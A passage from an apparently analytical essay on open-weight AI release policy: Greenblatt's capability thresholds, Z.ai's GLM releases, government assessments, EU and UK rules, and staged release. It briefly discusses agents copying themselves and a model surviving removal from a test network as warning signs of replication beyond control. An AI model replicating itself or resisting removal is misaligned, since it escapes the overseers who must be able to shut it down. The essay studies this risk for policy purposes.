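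A speed-up of 1.5 times would mean making a year's progress in eight months. The leading companies would reach that level first with their own models, so an open model that reached it several months later would mostly help weaker competitors catch up. One of Greenblatt's readers named North Korea as a state that probably could not train a leading model but might fine-tune one. More groups would then develop dangerous systems, even if the leaders went no faster.

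Open models meet part of Greenblatt's replication threshold, since the Qwen agents copied themselves when told to. GLM-5.3 might get further, because it is good at finding flaws that nobody planted. But the threshold also requires adaptation, so an agent that can only copy its files does not meet it.

A developer cannot wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold, because the proof may come after publication. If the timing of each threshold is uncertain by half a year and open models are four months behind closed ones, today's closed models are the best available warning. When one of them speeds up research by a factor of 1.5, or survives a serious attempt to remove it from a test network, developers of open models should assume that theirs will soon be able to do the same.

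Greenblatt guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish weights at that level, though he was far from certain. Z.ai's two-week delay supports his guess a little, since it shows that a company committed to open weights will hesitate, but Z.ai still published after the delay.

### Rules for models that anyone can copy

Governments have mostly examined open models after publication. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out. It published its findings on GLM-5.3 on 17 September, by which time people had been altering the model for weeks. These assessments help defenders but cannot prevent a release. Anthropic wants governments to test sufficiently capable models independently, including the successors to GLM-5.3.

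A government can also regulate some developers more easily than others. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two closed models while GLM-5.2 spread freely. American restrictions would not stop Z.ai from publishing. They could apply to American websites and cloud companies that distribute or run its models, but this would at most make abliterated copies harder to find.

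The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts openly licensed general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless they pose a "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose such a risk must also assess and reduce it. In *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published in September 2026, the British defence think tank RUSI urged the government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before criminals use them routinely. RUSI noted that most documented misuse so far had involved closed models, though misuse of open ones is harder to detect.

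The United States had not adopted a general federal ban on open weights by early December. An AI Frontiers essay, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that governments should restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. This standard is sensible for harms that society can observe and correct, but it works badly for a model that might replicate beyond control, because the evidence needed to justify restricting it might come only from the disaster itself.

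Many experts prefer staged release, in which a developer begins with hosted access and publishes the weights only as evidence of safety accumulates. A longer hosted stage gives people more time to fix vulnerable machines. If they fix half of the remaining ones every month, a two-week delay like Z.ai's leaves about 71 per cent exposed, while six months leaves less than 2 per cent. A longer stage also gives outsiders time to build better agents and show what the model can do while the developer can still decide to keep the weights private.
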